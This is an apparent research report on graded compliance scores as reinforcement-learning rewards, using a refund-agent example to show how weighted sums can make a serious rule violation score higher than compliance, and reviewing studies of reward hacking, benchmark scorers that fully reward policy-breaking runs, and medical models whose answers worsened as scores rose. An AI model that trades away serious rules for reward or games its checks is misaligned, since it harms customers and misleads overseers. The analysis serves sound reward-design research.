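# Graded Policy-Compliance Scores as Reinforcement-Learning Rewards for AI Agents: What They Teach

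## What is a graded compliance score, and how does it become a training reward?

A graded compliance score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how fully an AI agent followed a written set of rules during a task. The agent earns points for each rule it follows, with more points for more serious rules, so a run that breaks some rules still gets part of the total. Researchers use these scores to audit and compare agents. Some also use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which shifts the agent's behaviour toward whatever scores higher. An agent trained this way may learn to follow every rule, but it may also learn that it can make up for a serious breach by following minor rules, because the breach loses only a fixed number of points.

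### The agent and its rules

An agent, in this sense, is a language model that acts through tools, such as a function that looks up an order or one that sends money. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, describe the loop. At each step the model writes out some reasoning and proposes a tool call, the software environment executes the call, and the result goes back into the text that the model reads before its next step. The full record of one attempt at a task, with its messages, tool calls and results, is a trajectory. (Many papers say "trace" or "rollout" instead.)

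The operating policy is the set of written rules that the agent must follow. For example, the retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents, requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start, by email or by name and postcode, even if the customer has already supplied a user ID. Before changing the database, the agent must list the details of the change and get an explicit yes. It may help only one customer per conversation, it should not call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn, and it should hand over to a human if and only if the request falls outside what it can do. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls against formal rules, uses 17 rules to express this policy.

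A checker, which may be an ordinary program or another language model, then decides whether the trajectory broke each rule. In *Compliance as a Trust Metric*, Wu and Konstantinidis (2026) define a violation clearly, though they apply the definition to organisations' data logs and not to AI agents. Each rule has a trigger and a constraint, and a violation occurs when the trigger holds and the constraint fails. For example, a rule might require that the agent has confirmed who the customer is (the constraint) whenever it pays a refund (the trigger). Wu and Konstantinidis also object to pass/fail auditing because it gives one stray lookup the same result as a month of snooping. They measure severity by the number of records and data fields affected, how long the breaches continued, and a criticality between 0 and 1 that the rule's author sets in advance.

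Scores for agents tend to be cruder, with one fixed weight per rule or class of rules. This report distinguishes procedural checks, which test minor rules such as the order of two steps, from serious violations, which cause harm that no number of passed procedural checks can offset.

### The standard score, and a refund agent

Elkoussy and Perez define the score in its usual form. Give each rule *i* a positive weight $w_i$, let *V* be the set of rules that the trajectory broke, and compute

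$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in V} w_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}$$

that is, one minus the violated weight over the total weight. A trajectory that breaks nothing scores 1 and a trajectory that breaks everything scores 0. The formula leaves the weights open, as Elkoussy and Perez point out, and a great deal hangs on them. Equal weights can make the score brittle: a single early arithmetic slip may fail every later check that depends on the same number, so they give those checks less weight.

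An agent that handles refunds for an online shop might have a policy with 20 procedural checks, each of weight 1, such as reading the order before changing it, stating the amount, asking for confirmation, and making one tool call at a time. The policy also has one serious rule, of weight 5, that the agent must never refund a person whose identity it has not verified. The total weight is 25. This policy is similar to the retail policy in *LEANGUARD* but, with 21 rules, a little larger. Four attempts at the same refund might have the following results.

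| Attempt | Identity verified before refund | Procedural checks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | yes | 20 of 20 | 25/25 = 1.00 |
| Careless | yes | 15 of 20 | 20/25 = 0.80 |
| Unverified | no | 20 of 20 | 20/25 = 0.80 |
| Chaotic | yes | 10 of 20 | 15/25 = 0.60 |

The careless attempt and the unverified attempt get the same score. One serious violation lowers the score as much as five procedural failures, so the score's exchange rate is 5. The careless agent forgot some formalities, but the unverified agent may have paid a thief, so most shopkeepers would not consider the two attempts equally good.

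### From score to reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the attempt into a number called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-reward behaviour more likely and low-reward behaviour less likely. The cycle is the same for agents as for models that answer a single question, but each attempt is longer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, summarises the cycle as generating the whole trajectory, scoring the outcome and updating. Because a single reward at the end covers dozens of steps, some helpful and some not, it is difficult to work out which steps deserve credit.

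Much current work on agents uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. Older methods train a second model to predict how much reward to expect, and judge each attempt against that prediction. GRPO drops the second model. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and judges each against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

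Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt *i*, *G* is the size of the group, and $A_i$ is the advantage, which is how far the attempt's reward is above or below the group's average, measured in the group's standard deviations. Training makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When the reward comes only at the end, every token (word fragment) in the attempt receives the same advantage. The full method also clips the size of each update and, in its original form, penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

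If the four refund attempts form one group and the compliance score is the only reward, the mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. The clean attempt gets an advantage of about +1.41, the chaotic one gets about −1.41, and the careless and unverified attempts both get zero. GRPO receives only the four scores, so the update does not distinguish the careless attempt's forgotten formality from the unverified attempt's refund to a stranger.

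### Why trainers want partial credit

Giving a spotless attempt a reward of 1 and any other attempt 0 would avoid the tie, but it provides no training signal when all attempts in a group earn the same reward, because every numerator in the advantage formula is then zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes this point about any reward that gives most of a group the same score, however many of the attempts were wrong. The problem is worst on hard tasks. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) describes groups in which every attempt fails a pass/fail test, so there is no success to reinforce and the trainer has run the attempts without getting an update.

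A simple calculation shows how common this could be for the refund agent. Suppose it follows each of its 21 rules 90% of the time, independently of the others. It then follows all 21 in only about 11% of attempts, and a group of four attempts contains no fully compliant one about 63% of the time. If it follows each rule 80% of the time, that last figure rises to 96%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real rule violations are not independent, but they show how an agent that usually follows each rule can still rarely comply with a long policy in full.

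Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechGym*, measured the problem in voice customer-service agents. They sampled four attempts per task and scored them with the all-or-nothing success test from *τ²-Bench*. Only 16% of groups carried any training signal; in almost all the others, all four attempts failed. When they added 0.1 for every tool call that succeeded and subtracted 0.1 for every call that failed, the share rose to 99.6%. Four failures that had all scored 0 might now score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, so GRPO can rank them. An agent trained with the added credit went from 24% to 53% success on a separately built voice test. The added credit rewarded successful tool calls rather than compliance with rules, so the result supports partial credit in general more than compliance scores in particular.

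A compliance score supplies the same kind of gradation. Elkoussy and Perez recommend theirs as a reward for this reason, and train a small model on it with GRPO. The drawback is that partial credit has to rank failures, which pass/fail treats as equal. A group with no clean attempt still produces an update, and that update favours whichever flawed attempt scored highest under the chosen weights.

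### Weights in published scores

Published scores give examples of the weights designers choose. HarnessAudit, by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), audits agents across 210 tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and e-commerce. It separates low-severity violations, such as calling a tool the agent's role did not need, from high-severity ones, such as calling a tool forbidden to that role. Each low-severity violation adds 0.15 to the penalty and each high-severity violation adds 0.30, so one high-severity violation counts as much as two low-severity ones. The audit calculates separate penalties for tool use, resource access and information flow, caps each at 1, and averages the three.

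HarnessAudit differs from the standard formula in two respects. It penalizes every violation, so an agent that makes the same forbidden call three times is penalized three times, whereas *C* penalizes a broken rule once. It also caps the penalty in each account, so the amount a violation adds depends on the violations before it. After six low violations in one account, the penalty is 0.90, and a high violation then adds only the remaining 0.10, which is less than the first low violation added. After a seventh low violation, further violations in that account add nothing to the penalty.

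Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, measure how closely language models follow any rulebook a user supplies, from financial regulations to AI companies' own published specifications. Their formula has the same form as *C*, except that a rule can count as partly broken. They classify rules containing "must", "shall" or "may not" as hard, and rules with "should" or ambiguous wording as soft. They give hard rules a weight of 5.0 and soft rules 1.5. Only the ratio of these weights, 3.33, matters, because multiplying all weights by the same number leaves the score unchanged.

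That procedure keeps the designer's own opinions out, but a rule's wording is an unreliable guide to how much harm breaking it would do. Under the *τ²-Bench* retail policy, the agent "must" list the details of a change and will "have to" authenticate the customer. The first rule is clearly hard, but the second uses neither of the listed verbs and might well be classed as soft.

| Score | Minor breach | Grave breach | Exchange rate | Result if the only breach is one grave one |
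|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund example | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.80 |
| HarnessAudit (Liu and colleagues) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2, below the cap | 0.90, averaged over three accounts |
| BMMS (Rhodes and Singer) | 1.5 | 5.0 | 3.33 | 0.86, with 20 soft rules and one hard rule |

Neither team built its score to train agents. Liu and colleagues hide the rules from the agents and score each run only after it has ended. Rhodes and Singer give every model the same fixed set of test prompts and refuse to merge their several measures into one number. The exact weights may matter little for measurement, since the ranking of the models did not change when Rhodes and Singer varied the weight ratio from 1 to 7. This result does not carry over to training, because the weights in their comparison only changed how fixed answers were added up, while in training the answers themselves change in response to the weights.

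### Rewards that depend only on the outcome

The main alternative to scoring rules one by one is to score the result. *τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*, gives a reward of 1 if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent has told the customer everything required, and 0 otherwise. The designers choose each task so that the policy permits only one outcome, which should make the final database a good indicator of compliance. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), a study of agents on that benchmark, goes further, stating that an agent that violates any policy rule gets zero, even if it does what the customer asked.

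An audit of the successor benchmark contradicts that for its retail tasks. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) four times each on all 114 retail tasks of *τ²-Bench*, for 1,368 trials with no outside enforcement of the rules. They searched the trajectories for breaches of two rules that the scorer does not test explicitly. In 17 trials the agent looked up product information before authenticating the customer, and 13 of those trials received full reward. In three trials the agent modified an order's items and then changed its address in a later turn, which the policy forbids; all three received full reward. In eight more it sent both changes in the same batch, and six of these received full reward. They also found two fully rewarded trials in which the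 agent changed an address without first asking for confirmation.

This happens because the scorer compares final database states. A lookup doesn't change the database, so one made at the wrong time doesn't affect the score. Two changes made in the forbidden order can produce the same database as two made in the right order, and the benchmark's address tool accepts an address change made too late. The agent still loses its reward for some breaches because they alter the final state, and the tools reject certain prohibited operations.

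The two searches found at most 28 trials, about 2% of the total. Palumbo and colleagues did not train these models on the benchmark's reward, so the audit gives no evidence that agents learn to exploit the gap. It does show that a trainer who used this reward would give full reward to some runs that broke the policy.

The same problem could arise with the refund agent. Suppose the agent pays out the right amount without checking the caller's identity, and the caller happens to be the customer. The final database is correct, so an outcome-based reward gives this lucky attempt a 1, the same as the clean attempt. The graded score deducts 0.20 for the missing check, as much as for five missed formalities.

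## When does a weighted sum make a serious violation worth committing?

A customer asks the refund agent for money back on a damaged kettle but cannot prove who they are. The serious rule forbids a refund, so the agent should refuse and pass the case to a human. However, six of the 20 procedural checks assume a refund takes place. They require the agent to state the amount, get an explicit yes, pay to the original card, record a reason code, send a receipt and close the ticket. An agent that refuses fails these six but follows every other rule, so it scores 19/25, or 0.76. An agent that pays passes all 20 checks and breaks only the serious rule, so it scores 20/25, or 0.80.

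The checker makes no mistake here, and the forbidden refund still earns more than the refusal. To see when this happens in general, let each procedural check have weight *w* and the serious rule weight *W*. Compare a safe attempt that fails *a* checks with an attempt that breaks the serious rule and fails *b* checks. The total weight is the same for both and cancels out, so the violation scores higher when

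$$a - b > \frac{W}{w}$$

The right-hand side is the exchange rate, which is 5 for the refund agent. If the violation saves five checks, the two attempts tie, as the careless and unverified attempts did. If it saves six, the attempt with the violation scores higher.

Real training rewards use weights of this size. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues trained a customer-support agent with GRPO and deployed it (*Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, 2026). Their reward includes ten rule checks weighted from 0.1 to 0.5, so the heaviest weight is five times the lightest.

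Better drafting can remove some conflicts. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of agents that build financial spreadsheets, drops any conditional criterion that does not apply to the task and divides its weight among the others in its category. If the shop dropped the six refund checks for customers who cannot prove their identity, an agent that refused the refund would follow every remaining rule and score 1.00. This does not remove every conflict, though. If the shop requires every request to be settled in one conversation, that rule still applies to the kettle customer, and a handover breaks it.

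### When one attempt can keep every rule

A weighted sum with positive weights can make a serious violation the best option only if the agent can't reliably keep every rule. An attempt that keeps every rule gets the full score, and every other attempt gets less. The refund agent can keep every rule when the customer can prove their identity. The usual warning about weighted sums, that easy passes can make up for an important failure, applies when comparing two flawed attempts.

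Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give an example that shows how choosing between answers by their score differs from training a model on that score. One answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France. Another is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing, and with equal weights it scores higher. Anyone who used the score to choose between the two would choose the wrong answer. But an answer that named Paris and also had the heading and the closing would score higher than both, and a model trained on the score could learn to write it.

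Training may take time to find the best attempt, but the trade remains worthwhile at the end of training only if the clean attempt is impossible or less rewarding. A conflict between rules has this effect in the kettle case, and so does a limit on what the agent can do. Suppose the customer can prove their identity, but the agent may make only 20 tool calls. Each procedural check takes one call and verification takes six, so keeping all the rules would take 26. The agent can spend its 20 calls on procedure and score 0.80, or it can verify the customer, pass 14 checks and score 0.76, the same two scores as before. Skipping verification scores higher because the six calls it would take earn 6 points when spent on procedure and only 5 when spent on verification.

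Criteria can also differ in how hard they are to learn. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of training on weighted checklists, points out that the expected reward is a weighted sum of the probabilities of meeting each criterion. Meeting a criterion therefore adds its weight to the reward, however difficult it is. With equal weights, correctly deciding how urgently a patient needs care adds as much as reminding the patient to drink water, which the model can do with almost no training. The paper argues only about what the reward favours and does not prove that training must end with just the easy criteria met. If the model eventually learned both, the condition above would apply again and the answer that did both would score highest.

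*CompoWorld* (2026), which trains general-purpose agents, gives more weight to criteria that the agent seldom meets. This offsets differences in difficulty, but how seldom a criterion is met need not match how much harm violating it causes. A refund agent that usually verified its customers would get little reward for doing so, and could get more for a formality that it usually forgot.

### Long checklists, overlapping checks and capped penalties

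Adding procedural checks weakens the serious rule even if its weight stays at 5. With 20 checks, the rule accounts for 5/25, or 20%, of the score. With 100 checks, it accounts for 5/105, or just under 5%, and an agent that breaks only this rule scores 0.95.

This dilution leaves the exchange rate at 5, since one violation still lowers the score as much as five failed checks. But a single decision can now affect more checks. In the kettle case, refusing fails 30% of the checks. If the same share of a 100-item list depends on a refund, refusing fails 30 checks and scores 75/105, or 0.71, while paying scores 0.95. The advantage of paying grows from 0.04 to 0.24, and the serious rule would need a weight above 30 to reverse it.

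Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, measured how common dilution is in 60 scoring checklists that experts had written for professional and command-line tasks. For each checklist, they calculated the largest share of the score that a response could keep after failing exactly one essential criterion. The average was 95%, the same as for the refund agent with 100 checks. In 10 of the 48 checklists where they could compare the rankings, the weights tended to give more credit for less essential criteria. A language model simulating five expert personas judged which criteria were essential, so these figures depend partly on its outputs.

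*MBABench-2.0* guards against dilution by giving each category of criteria a fixed share of the score, however many criteria it contains. Suppose the shop fixes the serious rule at 20% and procedure at 80%. Each of 100 checks is then worth 0.8%, and the exchange rate rises to 25 checks per serious violation. A refusal that fails 30 checks loses 24% and a forbidden refund loses 20%, so they again score 0.76 and 0.80. Fixed shares stop a longer list of checks from making the problem worse, but any trade the original shares allowed is still possible.

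Overlapping checks distort the score similarly. Suppose the policy separately checks that the agent asked for confirmation, that the customer said yes, and that the yes came before the payment. One exchange then earns three points, and an agent that refuses the request misses all three because it has no reason to ask for confirmation. In Yang and colleagues' example about longer opening hours, a less informative answer wins because its recommendation meets three overlapping criteria.

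Duplicate criteria also make a requirement harder to remove from training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes randomly leaving out criteria so that the model cannot rely on any one of them. If a requirement appears in three criteria and the method drops each with probability 0.5, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. The paper therefore groups similar criteria and drops each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time. *ProCAP* (2026), a training method for agents on long tasks, avoids adding its scores for progress and adaptation because the same behaviour can earn both.

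Some overlap may be worth keeping. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), which has language models write criteria from the viewpoints of several roles, deletes only exact duplicates. If several roles independently ask for similar things, their agreement may show that the requirement matters. For the refund agent, overlap would help if a fraud officer, an accountant and a privacy lawyer each asked for an identity check, because the serious rule would gain weight. It would do harm if the repeated items were about receipts. Overlap changes the weights either way, so a designer should work out the exchange rate after grouping the checks that one act can satisfy.

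Caps also let an agent repeat a violation without further penalty. Because the standard formula counts a broken rule only once, an agent that pays the kettle customer three refunds in the same conversation loses five points for the first and nothing for the next two. Deducting points for every refund solves this until the score reaches its floor. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* defines the usual weighted-sum reward as limited to between 0 and 1, so once penalties have used up the points an attempt has earned, further violations don't lower the reward, just as they don't beyond HarnessAudit's caps.

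A penalty that multiplies the reward has a milder version of the same weakness, because it takes away less when the agent's answer is already poor. Stoianov and colleagues multiply a score for accurate and complete answers by a factor that falls when the agent breaks rules. If that factor were 0.5, a violation would reduce the reward by 0.40 for an answer that scored 0.80, but by only 0.05 for one that scored 0.10.

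### Does a heavier weight solve the problem?

The obvious response is to give the serious rule more weight. The 20 procedural checks are worth 20 points in total, so any weight above 20 is enough when the outcome of each choice is certain. An attempt that verifies the customer but fails every procedural check then scores more than an unverified refund with perfect procedure. With a weight of 25, refusing the kettle customer scores 39/45, or 0.87, and paying scores 20/45, or 0.44. A list of 100 one-point checks would need a weight above 100.

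The guarantee depends on the other rewards having a limit. If the reward has no upper bound, a large enough one can make breaking a norm worthwhile. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which proposes a design for norm-following agents, therefore advises against treating violations as a penalty on the reward. The refund agent's compliance score is bounded, but adding a bonus for each satisfied customer might remove that bound.

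Even a bounded score leaves the problem of risk. Suppose the agent refuses to pay the kettle customer but prepares a draft refund for a human to approve. Preparing the draft lets it record a reason code, so it fails five checks instead of six and scores 0.80 instead of 0.76. With probability *p*, however, the payment system sends the money before anyone has verified the customer. The agent has then broken the serious rule and scores 15/25, or 0.60. The draft has the higher expected score when

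$$0.80 - 0.20p > 0.76$$

which means when *p* is below 20%. With a weight of 25, one more pass still earns one point and a violation costs 25, so the draft pays whenever *p* is below 4%. In general, a route that gains *k* procedural passes of weight 1 pays when *p* is less than *k*/*W*.

| Weight of serious rule | Score for refusing | Score for paying | Draft pays if risk is below | Share of score per procedural check |
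|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 20% | 4.0% |
| 25 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 4% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 1% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Raising the weight lowers the acceptable risk but never to zero. At a weight of 25, an agent that handled 1,000 such customers with a 3% risk each time would gain 1,000 procedural passes, make about 30 unverified refunds, and still score higher. A heavier weight also shrinks each procedural check's share of the score, as the last column shows.

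Accepting a small risk of a serious violation can be reasonable. Every identity check lets some impostors through, and a shop that considers one unverified refund as bad as 25 missed formalities should accept a 3% risk of such a refund to avoid one missed formality. The trade is wrong when the weight understates the harm. If no number of procedural passes can make up for the harm, as the definition of a serious violation requires, then no finite weight is large enough. A strict priority order would reject the draft at any risk above zero, which has its own drawbacks.

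A designer would also have to find the right number. For every pair of criteria, Yang and colleagues ask a language model which matters more, then turn the answers into weights. A small Qwen model won 23.5% of comparisons on a test of chat quality after training with these weights, compared with 19.1% after training with equal weights and 16.7% before training. But they don't ask how much more one criterion matters. They assign the same ratio to every judgment that one matters more, and they choose that ratio separately for each benchmark. If the model judged the refund agent's serious rule more important than each of 20 equally important checks, the exchange rate would equal the chosen ratio, whether the violation lost the shop a kettle or got it sued. Better weights also don't always help. In the clinical training experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, reweighting the checklist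 did not stop answers from getting worse.

### The economists' multitask model

Economists have studied a similar problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who chooses an effort $t_i$ for each of several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. The employer sees only noisy signals of these efforts and pays a wage that is a weighted sum of the signals plus a fixed amount. In the version of the model closest to the refund agent, the worker's personal cost depends only on total effort, so more effort on one task raises the cost of adding effort to any other. Higher pay for one task then draws effort away from the rest. The paper's leading example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who neglects curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

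They show that it can be best to pay nothing for measured performance. Suppose a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how carefully the builder does it. If the homeowner pays for punctuality, the builder puts all effort into that and none into care, which makes the job worthless. With a fixed wage, the builder is willing to divide the effort as the homeowner asks. The proof assumes that the builder will do some work without a bonus, but not that the builder dislikes risk.

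The parallel fits the refund agent with 20 tool calls. The calls correspond to effort and the weights to pay rates, and each call used on procedure is unavailable for verification. The parallel also fits any serious rule whose violations the checker cannot detect, because following that rule earns no reward while the procedural checks compete for the agent's attention.

The lesson about dividing effort does not apply to the kettle case, where the agent has only two actions and can't do a little of each. The checker also sees the violation, and refusing takes no more effort than paying. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that when an employer can measure an activity without error, a linear wage can bring it to any desired level, as long as the burden on the worker rises smoothly and ever more steeply. In their model, a perfect checker and well-chosen weights would therefore be enough to get the worker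 to follow the serious rule.

In training, the rough equivalent of a fixed wage is a constant reward. It gives GRPO nothing to learn from, so the model keeps the habits it already had. That may be acceptable for tasks the model already does well, much as the builder works without a bonus, but a constant reward cannot teach an agent a policy that the agent does not yet follow. Holmstrom and Milgrom also observe that employers restrict what workers may do when performance is hard to measure, and that such restrictions can replace incentives. This point carries over more directly to agents. For example, a shop could lock the refund tool until an identity check succeeds.

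Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI agents. They assume that the quality of an agent's work has more dimensions than any evaluation measures, that the agent has limited resources, and that it responds to the evaluation. They also assume that the agent keeps some concern for what its designer wants. For a measured dimension *i* with reward weight $r_i$ and true importance $w_i$, the agent acts as if the weight were

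$$\tilde{w}_i = \lambda r_i + (1 - \lambda) w_i$$

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives its behaviour. For an unmeasured dimension, the first term disappears. They prove that the agent then puts too little effort into unmeasured dimensions, and their formula predicts the same for a measured dimension whose reward weight is too low. That second prediction is the relevant one for a compliance score, where the checker sees the serious rule but the designer has priced it too cheaply.

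The formula also suggests when an agent would refuse the trade. Suppose the shop considers an unverified refund as bad as 50 procedural failures, but the score gives it a weight of 5. The agent then gives it a weight of 5λ + 50(1 − λ). Six procedural checks outweigh this only if λ is above 0.98, so an agent that gave even 3% weight to the shop's own priorities would refuse the kettle customer. Wang and Huang define λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, but they do not measure it for any model, and training on the score could push it toward 1. They also note that their theorem does not apply if the evaluation covers every dimension, and that the distortion is weaker when effort on a measured dimension also improves an unmeasured one.

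### A fixed linear policy always has a price

Weights can sit in the agent's own way of choosing as well as in its reward. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study an agent that must choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. Each situation has task stakes $u_T$, which measure how strongly the task favours going ahead, and conduct stakes $u_C$, which measure how strongly the rule favours holding back. What they call a fixed linear policy chooses the task with probability

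$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_T u_T - \theta_C u_C)}}$$

where the weights $\theta_T$ and $\theta_C$ are the same in every situation. ("Policy" here means the agent's rule for choosing actions, as is usual in reinforcement learning, and not the shop's written rules.)

If the task has any positive weight, the probability of breaking the rule provably approaches 1 as the task stakes rise, however high the conduct stakes are. Setting the task weight to zero avoids this, but the agent then chooses the task at most half the time, even where people nearly always want it done. With finite weights, the probability of a violation is never exactly zero, so the agent cannot rule an action out.

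In a numerical example, Brennan and colleagues set up 144 situations, including 60 in which people never reward the task. The weights that fit best overall were 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for conduct. At conduct stakes of 2.5, where the task is always wrong, these weights give a violation probability of about 0.1% at the lowest task stakes in the example and 29% at the highest. The probability would pass 50% at task stakes of 3.4, which Brennan and colleagues call "the price of the rule".

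Brennan and colleagues make strong general assumptions: situations arise independently, every copy of the agent faces the same outcome, only copies that took the rewarded action survive, and there are so many copies that chance averages out. They need these assumptions to calculate the long-run loss from a poor policy. They need much weaker ones to show that a large enough gain elsewhere in the weighted sum can lead the agent to commit a serious violation. That result follows from the formula, and they show that it holds for any continuous curve that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the weighted difference grows.

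The result does not show that every agent trained on a weighted sum behaves this way. A language model can learn to treat some situations as exceptions, and its choices need not follow one formula. The result applies most closely when training rewards some randomness in the agent's choices, because the best policy for a weighted-sum reward can then take this form. By contrast, with 20 checks and a weight of 25, an agent that always chose the higher-scoring action would never knowingly pay the kettle customer, because procedure can never be worth more than 20 points. If the shop added a bonus of one point for every £10 refunded, that limit would no longer hold. Refusing would still score higher than paying for a £30 kettle, by 19 points to 3, but for a £250 coffee machine the forbidden refund would score higher, by 25 points to 19.

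## Has training on such scores produced the trade?

Experiments have produced the trade only in part. Researchers have trained language models on weighted medical checklists and seen the score rise while the answers got worse by physicians' criteria. Others have trained agents that learned to break a serious rule because doing so earned more reward, though their rewards were not graded compliance scores. Elkoussy and Perez trained an agent on a graded compliance score, and its compliance rose. But none of their rules guards against serious harm, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether an agent would give up a serious rule to satisfy many minor ones.

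### Medical answers that scored higher and got worse

The clearest experiment is in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to answer medical questions. Another language model judged whether each answer met the criteria on its question's checklist, typically 20 to 30 of them. The reward was the usual weighted sum. GRPO compared eight answers per question and ran for 300 steps.

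The researchers measured the results with two scores, each out of 100. Coverage is the score on HealthBench, a public set of medical conversations. It resembles the training reward because each conversation has its own grading criteria. Appropriateness is the score on a second set of criteria, which practising physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the particular person, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

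Training raised the 4B model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the 4B training, most of the loss came early, with appropriateness falling from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps and ending at 23.8.

After training, the model wrote about four times as much as before. To a user who wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters. The answer failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message, one of which requires that the emergency referral not get lost in a long text. Sometimes the model buried critical advice instead of omitting it. In another answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

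### Was the weighted sum to blame?

Answer length could explain the low appropriateness, so the researchers halved the maximum length and trained again. The answers came out 42% shorter, but appropriateness reached only 27.1. The researchers also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model drifts from its starting point. The strongest penalty kept appropriateness at 49.3, mainly because the model had hardly changed, and coverage rose only to 28.4.

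The data does not explain the fall either. When the researchers trained the model to imitate example answers from the same collection, with no reward, appropriateness rose to 66.3. Each example was the best of six by checklist score, so using the score to choose answers did not lower appropriateness the way using it as a reward did.

The score fell with every judge, though by different amounts. The figures above come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With GPT-5.6-luna, a model from another developer, the score was 33.7 for the untrained 4B model and 14.4 for the trained one. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the drop was much smaller, from 78.0 to 69.8.

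The researchers also tripled the weight of criteria tagged as critical, which made up 13.5% of the list, set the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and penalised needless tests. Appropriateness ended at 25.3, no better than before. However, the increase was moderate. If all criteria had started with equal weight, the critical ones would have held about 38% of the positive weight after the change, so the remaining criteria could still outweigh them. The test therefore doesn't show what would happen if the critical criteria outweighed all the others combined.

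Changing how the criteria combined did help. The researchers sorted the same criteria, word for word, into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met everything in it. Appropriateness rose to 34.9, recovering 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points. Another version, in which the judge read the whole checklist and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10, recovered slightly more.

| Qwen3-4B model | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
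|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strongest KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |

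A test made before any training supports the same conclusion. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a specific checklist item, without saying anything useful about it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward, which rose by 0.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1 points by which a harmless rewording changed it. An answer could therefore omit its most important advice, mention one checklist item, and still score well above the original. A designer can run this kind of test with little effort, and it would have revealed the problem before training began.

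These results are good evidence that the weighted sum did part of the harm. They also show a second cause, which is that the physicians' criteria reward clarity and restraint, while the training checklists mostly included neither. Earlier in 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues had found a similar reversal and blamed it on checklists that omit important failures. The new experiment partly supports that explanation. When the researchers added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person, the plain weighted sum reached 34.2, almost as high as with regrouping.

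The medical model did worse partly because it neglected things that nobody was scoring. That cause is absent from the kettle case, where the checker detects the unverified refund and this lowers the score. Only the part of the loss that regrouping recovers resembles the trade between a serious rule and many minor ones.

### Giving credit for whole groups of criteria

The researchers built a method on the grouping result and called it ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, such as ruling out an emergency, planning tests and deciding where to send the patient. It rewrites each group as a short paragraph. The paragraph ends with a failure clause, a sentence naming something that makes the answer fail the group whatever else it contains, such as delaying urgent care. The reward is

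$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}, \qquad \tilde w_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group *k*, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion *i* and 0 if it does not. The product is 1 only if every criterion in the group holds, and the group's weight is the sum of its members' weights. In practice the judge reads the paragraph and gives one verdict on the group.

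Under a weighted sum, meeting a criterion always earns its own weight. Under ProRubric, it earns the whole group's weight if the answer already meets every other criterion in the group, and nothing otherwise. An answer therefore earns nothing for meeting easy criteria in groups where it fails another criterion. If criteria were met independently and the rest of a group were met 10% of the time, meeting one more criterion would earn a tenth of the group's weight on average.

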